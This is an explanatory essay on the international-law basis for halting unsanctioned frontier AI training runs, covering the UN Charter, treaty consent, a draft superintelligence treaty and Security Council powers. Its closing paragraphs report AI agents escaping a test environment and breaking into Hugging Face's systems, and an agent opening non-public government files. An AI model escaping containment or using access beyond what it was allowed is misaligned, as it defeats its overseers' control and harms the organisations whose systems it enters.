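# Legal authority for international enforcement against unsanctioned frontier AI development

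## What would be enforced, against whom, and what the law forbids by default

An international limit on the most powerful AI systems would need a way to deal with people who ignore it. The legal question is whether the authority to stop them would belong to an international body, a group of states acting on its behalf, or only the government of the country where the work is happening. Most of the answer lies in law that predates these systems, mainly the United Nations Charter of 1945, the law of treaties, the rules on when a state is responsible for a wrong, the law of the sea and the laws of war.

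Today no international body has authority to halt the training of an AI model. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a forum for dialogue between governments, but their job is to assess evidence and build shared agreement (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026). In November 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still urging governments to create a framework with independent oversight by the following year (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). Six American companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, but it is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism (Report news agency, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). None of the existing proposals is law, including the framework convention that Singapore put forward (Garekar,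 *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026) and the oversight agency that Finland, Norway and more than twenty other countries want (IPS Journal, *Everyone involved, no one in charge*).

### The training run and the building around it

A frontier training run is the computation that produces an AI model at or near the limit of current ability. Thousands of specialised chips work together for weeks or months, using a vast body of data to adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The finished model is stored as a file. Developers measure the amount of computation by counting arithmetic operations, and proposed international limits usually cap that number.

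The amount of hardware is what makes outside control thinkable at all. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online essay by campaigners for a halt, put the requirement in 2025 at more than 100,000 chips running for months, each of them drawing about as much power as an average American home. The buildings have grown since. The largest site in operation in August 2024 had the computing power of about 80,000 H100s (a standard AI chip made by Nvidia), and by late May 2026 the record stood at about 760,000, in figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. That is a doubling every seven months. The leading site in November 2026, at New Carlisle, could supply its computing hardware with roughly 1,037 megawatts, as Epoch AI estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026); the whole city of San Diego draws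 about 800 on average. (Such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time.)

Large AI data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI finds them using satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and often works out their power from the cooling equipment visible on site. Campaigners roughly estimate that if a state put a data centre inside a mountain and ran it on diesel generators, it would need one tanker truck of fuel a day for 10,000 chips and twenty for 200,000.

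The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* treats computing power as one of the most promising things to monitor. Developers cannot do without it, and outsiders can detect and measure it. Outsiders can also withhold it, because chips are physical objects, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. The supply is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC of Taiwan, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the report.

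Satellite images can show a data centre's building and cooling plant, but not what its chips are computing. A data centre need not serve a single training run, as Epoch AI cautions, and several users may share one. Enforcers relying on outside observation will therefore often know where a forbidden run could be happening well before they know that it is, and shutting down the site would also stop any other users' work. Sites below about 100 megawatts are also harder to find, which matters more over time because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability.

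The company that trains a model often does not own the machines it uses. Amazon owns the New Carlisle site and Anthropic uses it. In the United Arab Emirates, a local company, G42, owns Stargate UAE, and Epoch AI lists OpenAI, an American company, as its user. An order to stop could therefore go to the developer, to the owner of the chips, or to whoever sells the spare parts and electricity. Only the host state, the state where the data centre stands, has an undisputed right to send officers inside.

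### What halting could mean

The mildest form of enforcement is an order issued before training starts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board described one model in which a developer would notify its host government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would check for that notification before granting access. A refusal would then stop the run without anyone having to enter a building. If an order fails, a government can fine the company or withdraw its licence, and other governments can cut off its supply of chips or impose economic sanctions on it or on the state that shelters it.

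Other, more technical measures would work through the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware with a built-in limit on computation, and clusters that shut down remotely or automatically once they pass a threshold. The paper acknowledges that much of this hardware is not ready. Experts disagree about whether it will ever exist in a form that rival states could use to check on each other. The Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Until such chips are in place, shutting down a foreign cluster remotely means breaking into its computers or cutting its power, which is legally very different from using a switch that the owner agreed to install.

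The next step is seizing the chips, which Al Ramiah and colleagues list among the responses to a violation that has already happened. Destruction, by sabotage or air attack, goes beyond anything on their list.

All of these actions leave the chips idle, and some may be physically similar, but their legality depends on who acted, where, and with whose permission. An electrician can lawfully throw the main breaker on a local court's order, but a foreign soldier who does so uninvited breaks international law, and probably already broke it by entering the country. Timing also matters, because once a training run has finished, the resulting model can be copied as easily as any other file. Seizing the chips a week later may prevent only the next run.

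### Two default rules

Developing a powerful technology is lawful unless the state concerned has accepted a limit or the UN Security Council has imposed one. The clearest authority is the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The United States had supplied weapons to rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government and had mined Nicaraguan ports. It complained, among other things, that Nicaragua had built up its army far beyond its needs. The Court declined to consider whether this was true, because it held that international law does not limit how heavily any state may arm, except through rules that state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise.

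An AI model is not in itself a weapon, so the passage does not directly settle the matter. But if general international law leaves a state free to stockpile tanks, it is hard to see how it could forbid that state to run a computation. The Lotus judgment of 1927, reproduced by WorldCourts, supports the same conclusion. In it, the Permanent Court of International Justice (the predecessor of today's court) held that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. States do have a duty of due diligence, which requires them to take reasonable steps to stop activity under their control from seriously harming others. However, that duty concerns harm, and deriving a ban on training from it would take much more argument.

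The Security Council can impose a limit on a state that has accepted none, because under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter all members agree to carry out its decisions. The Council must first adopt such a decision, since no standing rule imposes the limit in advance. Even for ordinary weapons, the Charter itself sets no limits. The General Assembly may recommend principles of disarmament, and the Council is responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments and submitting them to the members.

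Whether a training run is "unsanctioned" therefore depends on which state is judging it. States that signed a treaty may consider a run a breach even if it is lawful in a state that did not sign. Such treaties primarily bind governments, and the limit normally binds a company only through the law of the state where it operates.

The other default rule is that no state may use force or exercise police powers on another state's territory. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids members to use or threaten force against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the aims of the UN. The ban on foreign policing is older and broader. In the Lotus case, France argued that Turkey had to show a legal title to prosecute a French ship's officer over a fatal collision with a Turkish ship on the high seas. France lost, but the judges also stated,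 in the text at WorldCourts, what they called the first and foremost restriction on any state. Without a rule permitting it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State".

Under the judgment, a state has wide freedom to apply its own laws and courts to events abroad, but it may not go abroad to enforce them. A government could therefore make it a crime to train an unapproved model anywhere in the world, and arrest the company's directors if they passed through one of its airports. It could not send police to a data centre in another country, even peacefully. The International Court of Justice found in 1986 that flying aircraft over Nicaragua without permission was by itself a violation of its sovereignty.

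The same judgment suggests that a good cause would not change this. The United States had also accused Nicaragua of abusing human rights, and the International Court of Justice answered that force was not the appropriate way to monitor or ensure respect for those rights. The Court also considered a pledge that Nicaragua had made to the Organization of American States. It reasoned that even if the United States had been entitled to act in the organisation's place, it could not have used means that the organisation itself lacked, such as force. This reasoning applies almost unchanged to a future AI agency. If the agency has no power to use force, its members do not gain that power by claiming to act on its behalf.

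Enforcers must therefore show both that a limit binds the particular state and that the law permits what they plan to do on its territory. Proving that the state broke the limit does not establish that permission.

For force, there are three ways to get that permission:

- Consent. A government may invite foreign forces in. In the Nicaragua case the Court accepted that a government's request can justify an intervention and refused to extend this to a request from the opposition.
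- Authorisation by the Security Council. Under Chapter VII of the Charter the Council may use or authorise force once it has found a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and considers milder measures inadequate. Regional organisations need its authorisation before they take enforcement action of their own.
- Self-defence. Article 51 preserves the right of a state to defend itself, alone or with others, "if an armed attack occurs". Uses of force less grave than an armed attack do not open that right.

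Danger alone, however great, is not one of these three headings, so anyone who wants to use force to stop a dangerous training run has to fit the danger under one of them.

The law on when states may use force determines whether an operation may begin. Once an armed conflict exists, the laws of war govern how states use force, including what they target and how they treat civilians. These laws bind both sides equally, regardless of which was in the right at the start.

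### Four test cases

How the law applies depends on the facts, so a specific example helps. Suppose a large group of states has concluded a treaty that forbids training a model with more than a set amount of computation without the approval of an international body. Someone does it anyway, on about 150,000 chips, and the enforcers (the body itself and any states acting for it) find out some weeks before the run would finish.

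In Case 1, a company is training the model in a data centre rented from a second company, which owns the chips. The host state belongs to the treaty, has written the ceiling into its own law, and wants the run stopped. The developer has broken that domestic law, but the host state has not breached any obligation as long as it acts to stop the run.

Case 2 has the same two companies and the same building, but the host government refuses to step in, perhaps because it taxes the site or hopes to use the model. Much may depend on whether the state joined the treaty. A state that joined is breaking its own promise by refusing. If it never joined, then under the first default rule neither the state nor the company has broken any international limit, unless the Security Council has imposed one, and the run is "unsanctioned" only in the view of others.

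In Case 3, a defence ministry owns the chips and its own employees run them at a guarded site on national territory, with no company involved. The state joined the treaty and is hiding the run from the other members. The state itself is in breach from the start, and enforcers would be trying to stop the same authority they would normally ask for help.

In Case 4, a company has put its own chips on a ship and anchored it on the high seas, outside any state's waters. The nearest thing to a host state is the flag state, where the ship is registered. The 1927 dispute between France and Turkey was partly about how far a flag state's authority over a ship excludes that of other states. This flag state belongs to the treaty but has passed no law to apply the ceiling on board, and it has no navy. The company has its headquarters in a third country. This case is the least realistic of the four at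 present scale, because the campaigners calculate that a ship with this many chips, if it ran on diesel, would burn about fifteen tanker trucks of fuel a day. It would need constant resupply, and the supply vessels would have to load in some state's port.

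## Consent: what states can authorise by treaty

Of the four cases, Case 1 is the easiest in international law, because the host government wants the run stopped. It can send its own police. If it lacks the skill or the staff, it can invite foreign engineers or even foreign soldiers. Article 20 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) gives the rule. Valid consent by a state to a particular act removes the wrongfulness of that act towards that state, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent. (The articles are not a treaty, but lawyers generally regard them as a statement of customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they accept them as binding.)

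A host state that asks a foreign team to cut the power to one cluster has not agreed that the team may copy the half-trained model, question the staff or enter a second building. The state can also withdraw its invitation abruptly. In the late 1990s the Democratic Republic of the Congo let Ugandan troops operate against rebels near their common border. The International Court of Justice held in 2005 that this permission covered only that area and purpose, and that the Congolese government could end it without any formality. A state could withdraw an invitation to stop a training run just as easily. If a new minister took office during the operation and withdrew consent because she wanted the model, the foreign team would have to leave.

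A treaty makes consent harder to withdraw, because a member that changes its mind must follow whatever exit procedure the treaty contains. But a treaty binds only the states that join it. The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (United Nations, 1980) provides in Article 34 that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent. Under Article 35, an outside state takes on a duty only by accepting it expressly in writing. So if the host state in Case 2 never joined, the treaty would not bind it even if 150 other governments had signed. Article 38 recognises that a treaty rule can also come to bind outsiders as custom. That usually takes years of consistent practice, and a state that objected from the start, as one sheltering a forbidden data centre presumably would have, can generally stay outside the new rule.

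### Agreeing in advance to the use of force

A harder question is whether a state can agree by treaty that others may use force on its territory if it breaks a limit, and whether that agreement is still valid if its government objects at the time. States have signed similar agreements at least twice.

When Cyprus became independent in 1960, it signed a Treaty of Guarantee with Britain, Greece and Turkey to protect its new constitutional order. Under Article IV, the three guarantors must consult each other if someone breaches the treaty. If they cannot agree on joint action, each reserves the right to take action alone, solely to restore the state of affairs the treaty created. Turkey relied on this clause when it landed troops in July 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military government. Cyprus had long maintained that "action" did not include military action and that, if it did, the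 clause conflicted with the UN Charter. The Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention without ruling on the clause, and Turkish troops are still on the island.

Article 4(h) of the African Union's founding treaty, the Constitutive Act of 2000, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in response to war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. Only the Assembly, in which every member has a seat, can decide to use it. The Union came close to using it in December 2015, when its Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi and threatened to invoke Article 4(h) if the government refused to admit the force. The government refused, and the heads of state dropped the plan the following month.

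The main legal objection to such clauses concerns peremptory norms, the few rules so basic that states cannot contract out of them. The ban on aggressive force is the standard example. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, and Article 26 of the articles on state responsibility prevents consent from excusing a breach of one. Article 103 of the UN Charter also gives members' Charter obligations priority over their obligations under any other agreement, so Article 2(4) would prevail over a clause permitting air strikes if the two conflicted.

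Defenders of advance consent reply that force a state has agreed to is not force against that state, so Article 2(4) does not apply and the states involved are not contracting out of it. Something like this must be true, or no government could lawfully invite foreign troops to help it fight rebels, which governments do regularly.

That reply is convincing when the government consents at the time force is used, but under an advance clause the government may by then object. If its objection cancels the earlier consent, the clause adds little to an ordinary invitation. If it does not, the clause permits force against a state that is resisting it, which is very close to what Article 2(4) exists to prevent. Lawyers have not settled this, so an AI treaty that depended on advance consent to air strikes would rely on one of the least certain parts of the law. It would stand a better chance with a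 narrow trigger and a collective decision, as in the African Union's clause, than with the discretion that the Cyprus treaty left to each guarantor. Advance consent to inspections, or to a shutdown switch that others can operate, avoids the problem because neither involves force.

### The powers of existing treaty bodies

Members of existing arms-control bodies have consented to much less. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, sends inspectors to its members and reports to a Board of Governors from 35 countries. When a state breaks its obligations, the agency can only withdraw technical help, suspend the state's membership rights and refer the case to the UN Security Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five security agreements and found that the IAEA has no authority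 to act against a state directly. It supplies information to the Security Council, which decides whether to impose sanctions or take military action.

Enforcing a treaty can take more than a decade, as it did with Iran. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then found violations, and the agency reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015, Iran agreed to a deal that limited the programme.

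The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has a stronger right of entry. Any member that suspects another of a breach can request a challenge inspection, which can begin 12 hours after notification. Wasil and colleagues note that the suspected state cannot refuse it. But the organisation's response to a proven breach is still mild. After Syria used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections, it lost some of its rights and privileges under the treaty. In serious cases the organisation can also recommend collective measures to its members and bring the matter to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

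Neither body may use force, and under the *Nicaragua* judgment its members cannot do so in its name. An AI agency modelled on them could enter the data centre in Case 3 if the treaty gave it a right of entry and the government honoured that right. If soldiers blocked the gate, the inspectors could only report it.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest proposal for an AI treaty and is meant to close this gap. It contains fifteen draft articles with a commentary on each. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task). They accept that the political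 will for such a treaty does not exist and offer the text as an illustration for governments to negotiate over.

The draft treaty forbids training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic performed). Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present at the site. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train freely. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of existing models, and the treaty's technical body can make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

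These ceilings are low compared with existing training runs. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by mid-2025. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language guide to the draft, puts about 30 models above 10^25. A state that joined would agree to keep its companies well below what they could already do, so "unsanctioned" would cover many runs that nobody would now call frontier.

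Article II of the draft treaty presumes that any development that breaks the limits without authorisation is aimed at superintelligence, which it defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft relies on a presumption because no inspector could prove that an unfinished training run would produce such an AI. Enforcers need only show how much computation took place, and the text gives the developer no way to rebut the presumption, even if the model only forecasts the weather. States can agree to such a rule among themselves, but they cannot rely on it against a state outside the treaty, for which the aim would remain a question of fact.

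The draft uses consent best in its powers to stop a training run without force. Parties must put every cluster larger than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, into declared facilities that inspectors can access. The technical body can order a pause if monitoring detects worrying behaviour. If nobody can verify what the chips are doing, the operator must power them off. Verification may also include mechanisms inside the chips that let the treaty's governing council disable them remotely. If a party has agreed to such a mechanism and the council uses it within the agreed terms, Article 20 fully covers the act. However, the commentary estimates that robust hardware of this kind will take two to five years to develop.

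That governing council, called the Executive Council, initially has two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus. Amendments take effect once the Executive Council agrees on them, and the head of the technical body can change the computation limits for up to thirty days without anyone's approval. A smaller state that joined would therefore be accepting future rules written by two other governments. Treaties can validly provide for this, but the further a new rule departs from the original text, the weaker the claim that the smaller state agreed to it.

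*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is a sister version for the general public. Its drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law. It proposes a broader council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, which can approve a challenge inspection by majority vote.

In Scher and colleagues' version, the Executive Council must approve a challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States and China can each block an inspection of their own sites. The host state must grant access within 24 hours of approval. Meanwhile, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The inspected state and the requesting state must both approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

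Article XI governs disputes. A party with a concern notifies the state it suspects, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If this does not resolve the concern, the matter goes to the Executive Council. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

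### Protective Actions

The draft goes beyond existing treaties in Article XII, on Protective Actions. The article's first paragraph declares that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every party and invokes the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Whether that claim is valid depends on the law of self-defence.

Paragraph 2 allows a party to act when there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else, whether or not they are party to the treaty, is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the treaty's rules or imminently intends to. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", the party must first try other approaches, such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. Paragraph 3 lists the permitted actions, which are sabotaging by cyber operations,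 seizing chips, physically disabling facilities, and using military force to destroy the hardware.

The Executive Council may recommend a Protective Action, but a single party can judge the evidence for itself and strike without a collective decision. Strangely, the draft requires both Washington and Beijing to agree before inspectors can visit a data centre, but lets a party bomb it without the agreement of either. On this point the draft is closer to the Cyprus treaty than to the African Union's, but it omits the Cyprus treaty's duty to consult the other guarantors first.

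MIRI's defence is that having no treaty would be worse, because states that grasp the danger may attack anyway, and a treaty can at least offer them other options first and restrain them if they do attack. Scher and colleagues add that deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences in advance. These may be good policy reasons, but they do not make the target's consent any more valid.

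The next four paragraphs supply the restraint:

- Paragraph 4 requires parties to minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".
- Paragraph 5 forbids using an action as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime, extracting resources or pursuing wider military aims. It also bans annexation and permanent occupation, and requires the action to stop once the coalition verifies that the threat has gone.
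- Paragraph 6 requires a public statement, at the start or as soon as security permits. The acting state must explain its purpose, identify its targets, set the conditions for stopping and commit to stop when they are met.
- Paragraph 7 ends the action when the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has ceased, when the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the chips, or when the acting state itself decides that the threat has abated.

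These limits have legal force because they define the consent. A party that validly agrees to Protective Actions agrees only to those that meet these conditions, so a strike that does not meet them loses whatever protection Article 20 would have given it.

Under paragraph 8 the parties agree not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocative, not to answer them with reprisals or sanctions, and not to regard them as aggression or as grounds for using force. This waiver applies only among the parties. In Case 2, a host state that never joined keeps all its rights, including the right to complain to the Security Council, and so does any other non-party whose citizens are killed in the attack. Even a party is bound by the waiver only if the action met the requirements, and a government whose data centre has been attacked will almost certainly deny that it did. The waiver also doesn't determine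 whether an armed conflict has begun, because that depends on the facts.

Paragraph 9 makes the Executive Council responsible for judging an action after it has been taken. If the council finds that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can respond under Article XI. But the council has only two members and acts by consensus, so it is unlikely to condemn either of them. Article XII of *If Anyone Builds It* improves on this slightly by requiring the council to report its findings to a conference of all the parties.

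The draft's claim is strongest in Case 3, where a government signed Article XII and then hid a run in a defence ministry. That government has consented, on paper, to the destruction of its chips. The Cyprus treaty left open whether such consent still holds if the government objects at the time of enforcement. As precedents for Protective Actions, Scher and colleagues cite Security Council sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. They present these cases as evidence that such measures are feasible, which the cases do show, but the cases do not help settle the question of consent because none of the targets had agreed to the measures.

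Article XII could also undermine the consent it depends on. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it was procured by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter. The draft explicitly allows military action against states that have not joined, so a state that joined because it feared an air strike could later argue that its consent was never valid.

### States that withdraw

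The draft agreement is deliberately hard to leave. Under Article XV a party may withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a condition borrowed from older arms-control treaties, but it must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must hand all its covered chip clusters and chip-making equipment to a custodian approved by the Executive Council, or make them permanently inoperable. These duties are legally sound because the state is still a party while it performs them.

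The article then provides that a state which has left remains subject to Protective Actions. Treaties can preserve some obligations after a member leaves, but the article itself calls such a state a non-party, and consent to force is very weak once the state has left and its government no longer agrees. Scher and colleagues point to North Korea, which faced UN sanctions after its 2006 nuclear test even though it had already left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those sanctions came from the Security Council, which can bind a state whatever treaties it has left, so they don't show that the other parties to a treaty can do the same.

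### Whether the procedure is fast enough

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision that the draft uses as its yardstick. In real training, chips reach perhaps half their rated speed. The time a cluster of *N* chips needs to reach the ceiling is therefore

10^24 ÷ (*N* × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5) seconds.

For 10,000 chips that comes to about 202,000 seconds, or 56 hours.

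| H100 chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Ease of finding the site, as Scher and colleagues judge it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 4 years | possibly quite difficult |
| 1,000 | about 23 days | unclear |
| 10,000 | about 56 hours | probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | under 6 hours | easy |

(Training with 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the speed, which is why the draft's commentary gives two years for 16 chips.)

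The suspected state has five days to explain itself. In that time, 10,000 chips would perform about 2.1 × 10^24 operations, more than twice the limit. If the Executive Council then ordered an inspection at once and the state took its full 24 hours to admit the inspectors, the total would be nearly 2.6 × 10^24. The 150,000 chips in the test cases would exceed the limit in under four hours.

This is less damaging than it looks. Developers must report any run above 10^22 FLOP before they start, so a large unapproved run breaks the treaty from its first hour, and enforcers do not have to wait for it to reach 10^24. Crossing 10^24 is also not necessarily dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose that threshold because they expect models below it to be safe with current methods, and because it leaves some room for better algorithms. In the test cases, enforcers discover a far larger run with weeks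 still to go, which leaves enough time for a procedure lasting six or seven days.

But better algorithms will shrink the margin. The draft relies on an estimate that they cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained at the ceiling in two years would match one that needs nine times as much computation today. The commentary acknowledges that even five days may be too long.

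Article XII lets a party skip sanctions and the Security Council in a time-sensitive situation. When a mid-sized cluster can pass the training limit over a weekend, a government could call almost any suspected breach time-sensitive, and the exception could easily become the normal route. A fixed rule would be safer, such as one that let a party act alone only if the accused state had refused an inspection or the remote switch had failed.

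### Treaties with lighter enforcement

Most other proposals stop well short of Protective Actions. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, with regulation from 10^21, but leaves each state to halt forbidden runs at home. States must test emergency plans to show that they can stop a run just before or after it crosses the ceiling. They report suspected violations to the Security Council and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. An international agency would come later, if talks on creating one succeeded.

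Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals of the preceding two years and found thresholds for regulation ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Their own treaty would have national AI safety institutes audit large models during development. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to ensure that the developer paused. Under another plan in their review, by Trager and others, an international organisation would certify that a state enforces the standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

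These designs raise few problems of consent, since every halt happens under the host state's own authority and every penalty is one that states may generally impose anyway. They would deal with Case 1 completely. In Case 2 they put pressure on the host state, but this may not work in time. In Case 3 they fail if the government is determined to continue, because the authority with the duty to stop the run is also conducting it.

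Such a government may be rare. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that an agreement on superintelligence may need little enforcement. They start from the beliefs of people who want the United States to race for it, that superintelligence would bring decisive military power and that states are rational and want to survive. They reason that, if these beliefs are right, a race is terrible for everyone in it. Rivals would have reason to attack before the leader finished, the winner could lose control of the superintelligence, and whoever did control it could overturn the winner's own political system.

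They model the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 points to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is above one in nine. Inspections would not have to be perfect to give states that much confidence, and the fear of conflict "may be enforcement enough".

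The argument usefully challenges the assumption that every treaty needs military force behind it, but it still depends on the threat of force. If fear of attack makes states comply, someone must be credibly willing to attack, and Article 2(4) forbids threats of force as well as its use. The result also depends on both sides believing that superintelligence is as dangerous as Katzke and Futerman assume, and a government that thinks the risk is small would put very different numbers in the table. Their analysis also concerns great powers, whereas the company in Case 2 may care more about its investors than about strategic stability, and its host may be a small country that could never build such a model itself and sees the data centre as its one chance to have a share in it.

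## The UN Security Council's power to order or authorise a halt

The host state in Case 2 can decline to join an AI treaty, but it is almost certainly a member of the United Nations, so Security Council decisions bind it. The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) and ten elected members. It has never used its powers against an AI project, so the closest precedents come from its actions on Iraq, Iran, terrorism and disease.

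### From a finding to an order

The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter only if it first finds, under Article 39, a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Without such a finding, it can still investigate and make recommendations. A breach of the peace normally means fighting between states, and aggression means an attack by a state, so a training run could only be a threat to the peace.

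Article 40 lets the Council call for provisional measures, which keep a situation from getting worse without changing anyone's legal rights. A pause fits this description well, because a developer that saves its work regularly can resume a run with little loss. In July 2006, the Council invoked Article 40 in Resolution 1696 and demanded that Iran suspend all uranium enrichment, including research, with the IAEA to verify the suspension. Iran replied that the Non-Proliferation Treaty protected its right to enrich for peaceful purposes, and it kept enriching. This is close to the situation in Case 2, because the Council was demanding a stop to a technical activity that the state considered lawful and that had not yet hurt anyone.

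Article 41 of the UN Charter lets the Council order binding measures short of armed force. Its examples include cutting trade, transport and communications, but the list is open-ended. The Council used this article against Iran in December 2006, when it banned the supply of certain nuclear goods and froze assets. Against a training run, the Council could forbid all states to sell chips or spare parts to the site, order them to cut the site's network connections, or require the host state to admit inspectors. It could also impose sanctions on the developer by name.

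Article 42 allows the Council to authorise force without waiting for sanctions to fail, as long as it considers that they would be inadequate. This matters when a training run could finish in weeks.

Because of Article 103, the duty to obey the Council under Article 25 also prevails over members' other treaties. Libya tested this before the International Court of Justice in 1992. The United States and Britain wanted it to surrender two men suspected of blowing up an airliner over Lockerbie, and Libya argued that an aviation treaty allowed it to try them at home. While the Court was considering the case, the Council ordered Libya to comply. The Court then declined to protect Libya's treaty rights for the time being, because the duty to obey the Council appeared to prevail. A state that shut a foreign-owned data centre on the Council's orders could use the same reasoning if an investment treaty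 protected the owner.

A resolution that halted a run would need to contain several things:

- A finding that the run, or a defined class of runs, threatens the peace.
- Binding language. The Council normally writes that it is acting under Chapter VII and that it "decides" something. When it only "urges" or "calls upon" states, they can usually treat the text as advice.
- A named state and a measurable act. The Council could require the host state to ensure that a particular site does no further training after a certain hour, and that nobody copies the partly trained model. If it only demanded an end to "dangerous AI development", the host could claim to have complied.
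- A body to verify the halt, with a right to enter the site and read its records.
- A consequence for refusal. If that consequence is force, the text should specify which states may use it, for what purpose, until what date, and who decides that the time has come.
- A way to end. Unless the text has an expiry date, the measures continue until the Council votes to lift them, and any permanent member can block that vote.

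Such a resolution is scarcely needed in Case 1. It would change most in Case 2, where a host state that had no obligation to the treaty's members would acquire a duty to stop the run. In Case 3, the government is already in breach, and the resolution would add sanctions or permission to use force. In Case 4, the Council could bind the flag state and authorise other navies to board the ship, as it did in 2015 for vessels suspected of smuggling migrants from Libya.

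### Whether a training run can threaten the peace

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. The best-known judicial discussion of the term is in a 1995 decision on jurisdiction by the Appeals Chamber of the tribunal that the Council had created to try war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. Duško Tadić, the tribunal's first defendant, argued that the Council had no power to set up a criminal court. The Appeals Chamber disagreed. It described a threat to the peace as more of a political concept than a legal one, and it accepted that the Council has wide discretion in choosing how to respond. But it also held that the Council has only the powers that the Charter gives it, and that a finding of a threat must at least stay within the Charter's purposes and principles.

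The Council has used this discretion broadly. In September 2014, it found in Resolution 2177 that the unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security. Members feared that the epidemic would cause unrest and undo the recovery of Liberia and Sierra Leone from civil war. The resolution shows that a threat need not involve a weapon or an unlawful act. It is a weaker precedent for a compulsory halt, because Ebola had already killed more than 2,000 people and the Council did not invoke Chapter VII, but mostly urged governments to send help and keep their borders open. Rivalry between China and the United States delayed any resolution on Covid-19 for more than three months, and the text they accepted in July 2020 called the pandemic only "likely to endanger" peace.

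Weapons proliferation is a closer comparison because the Council acts against it before harm occurs. It has long treated the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a threat in itself. The Council could reason the same way about a model that could help its owner make such weapons or carry out large cyberattacks.

By September 2026, the Security Council's members had real incidents to consider in which AI systems had acted against their instructions and across a border. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. The Indian Express reports that Australia's prime minister said an OpenAI agent had got into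 an Australian government website in June and opened non-public files.

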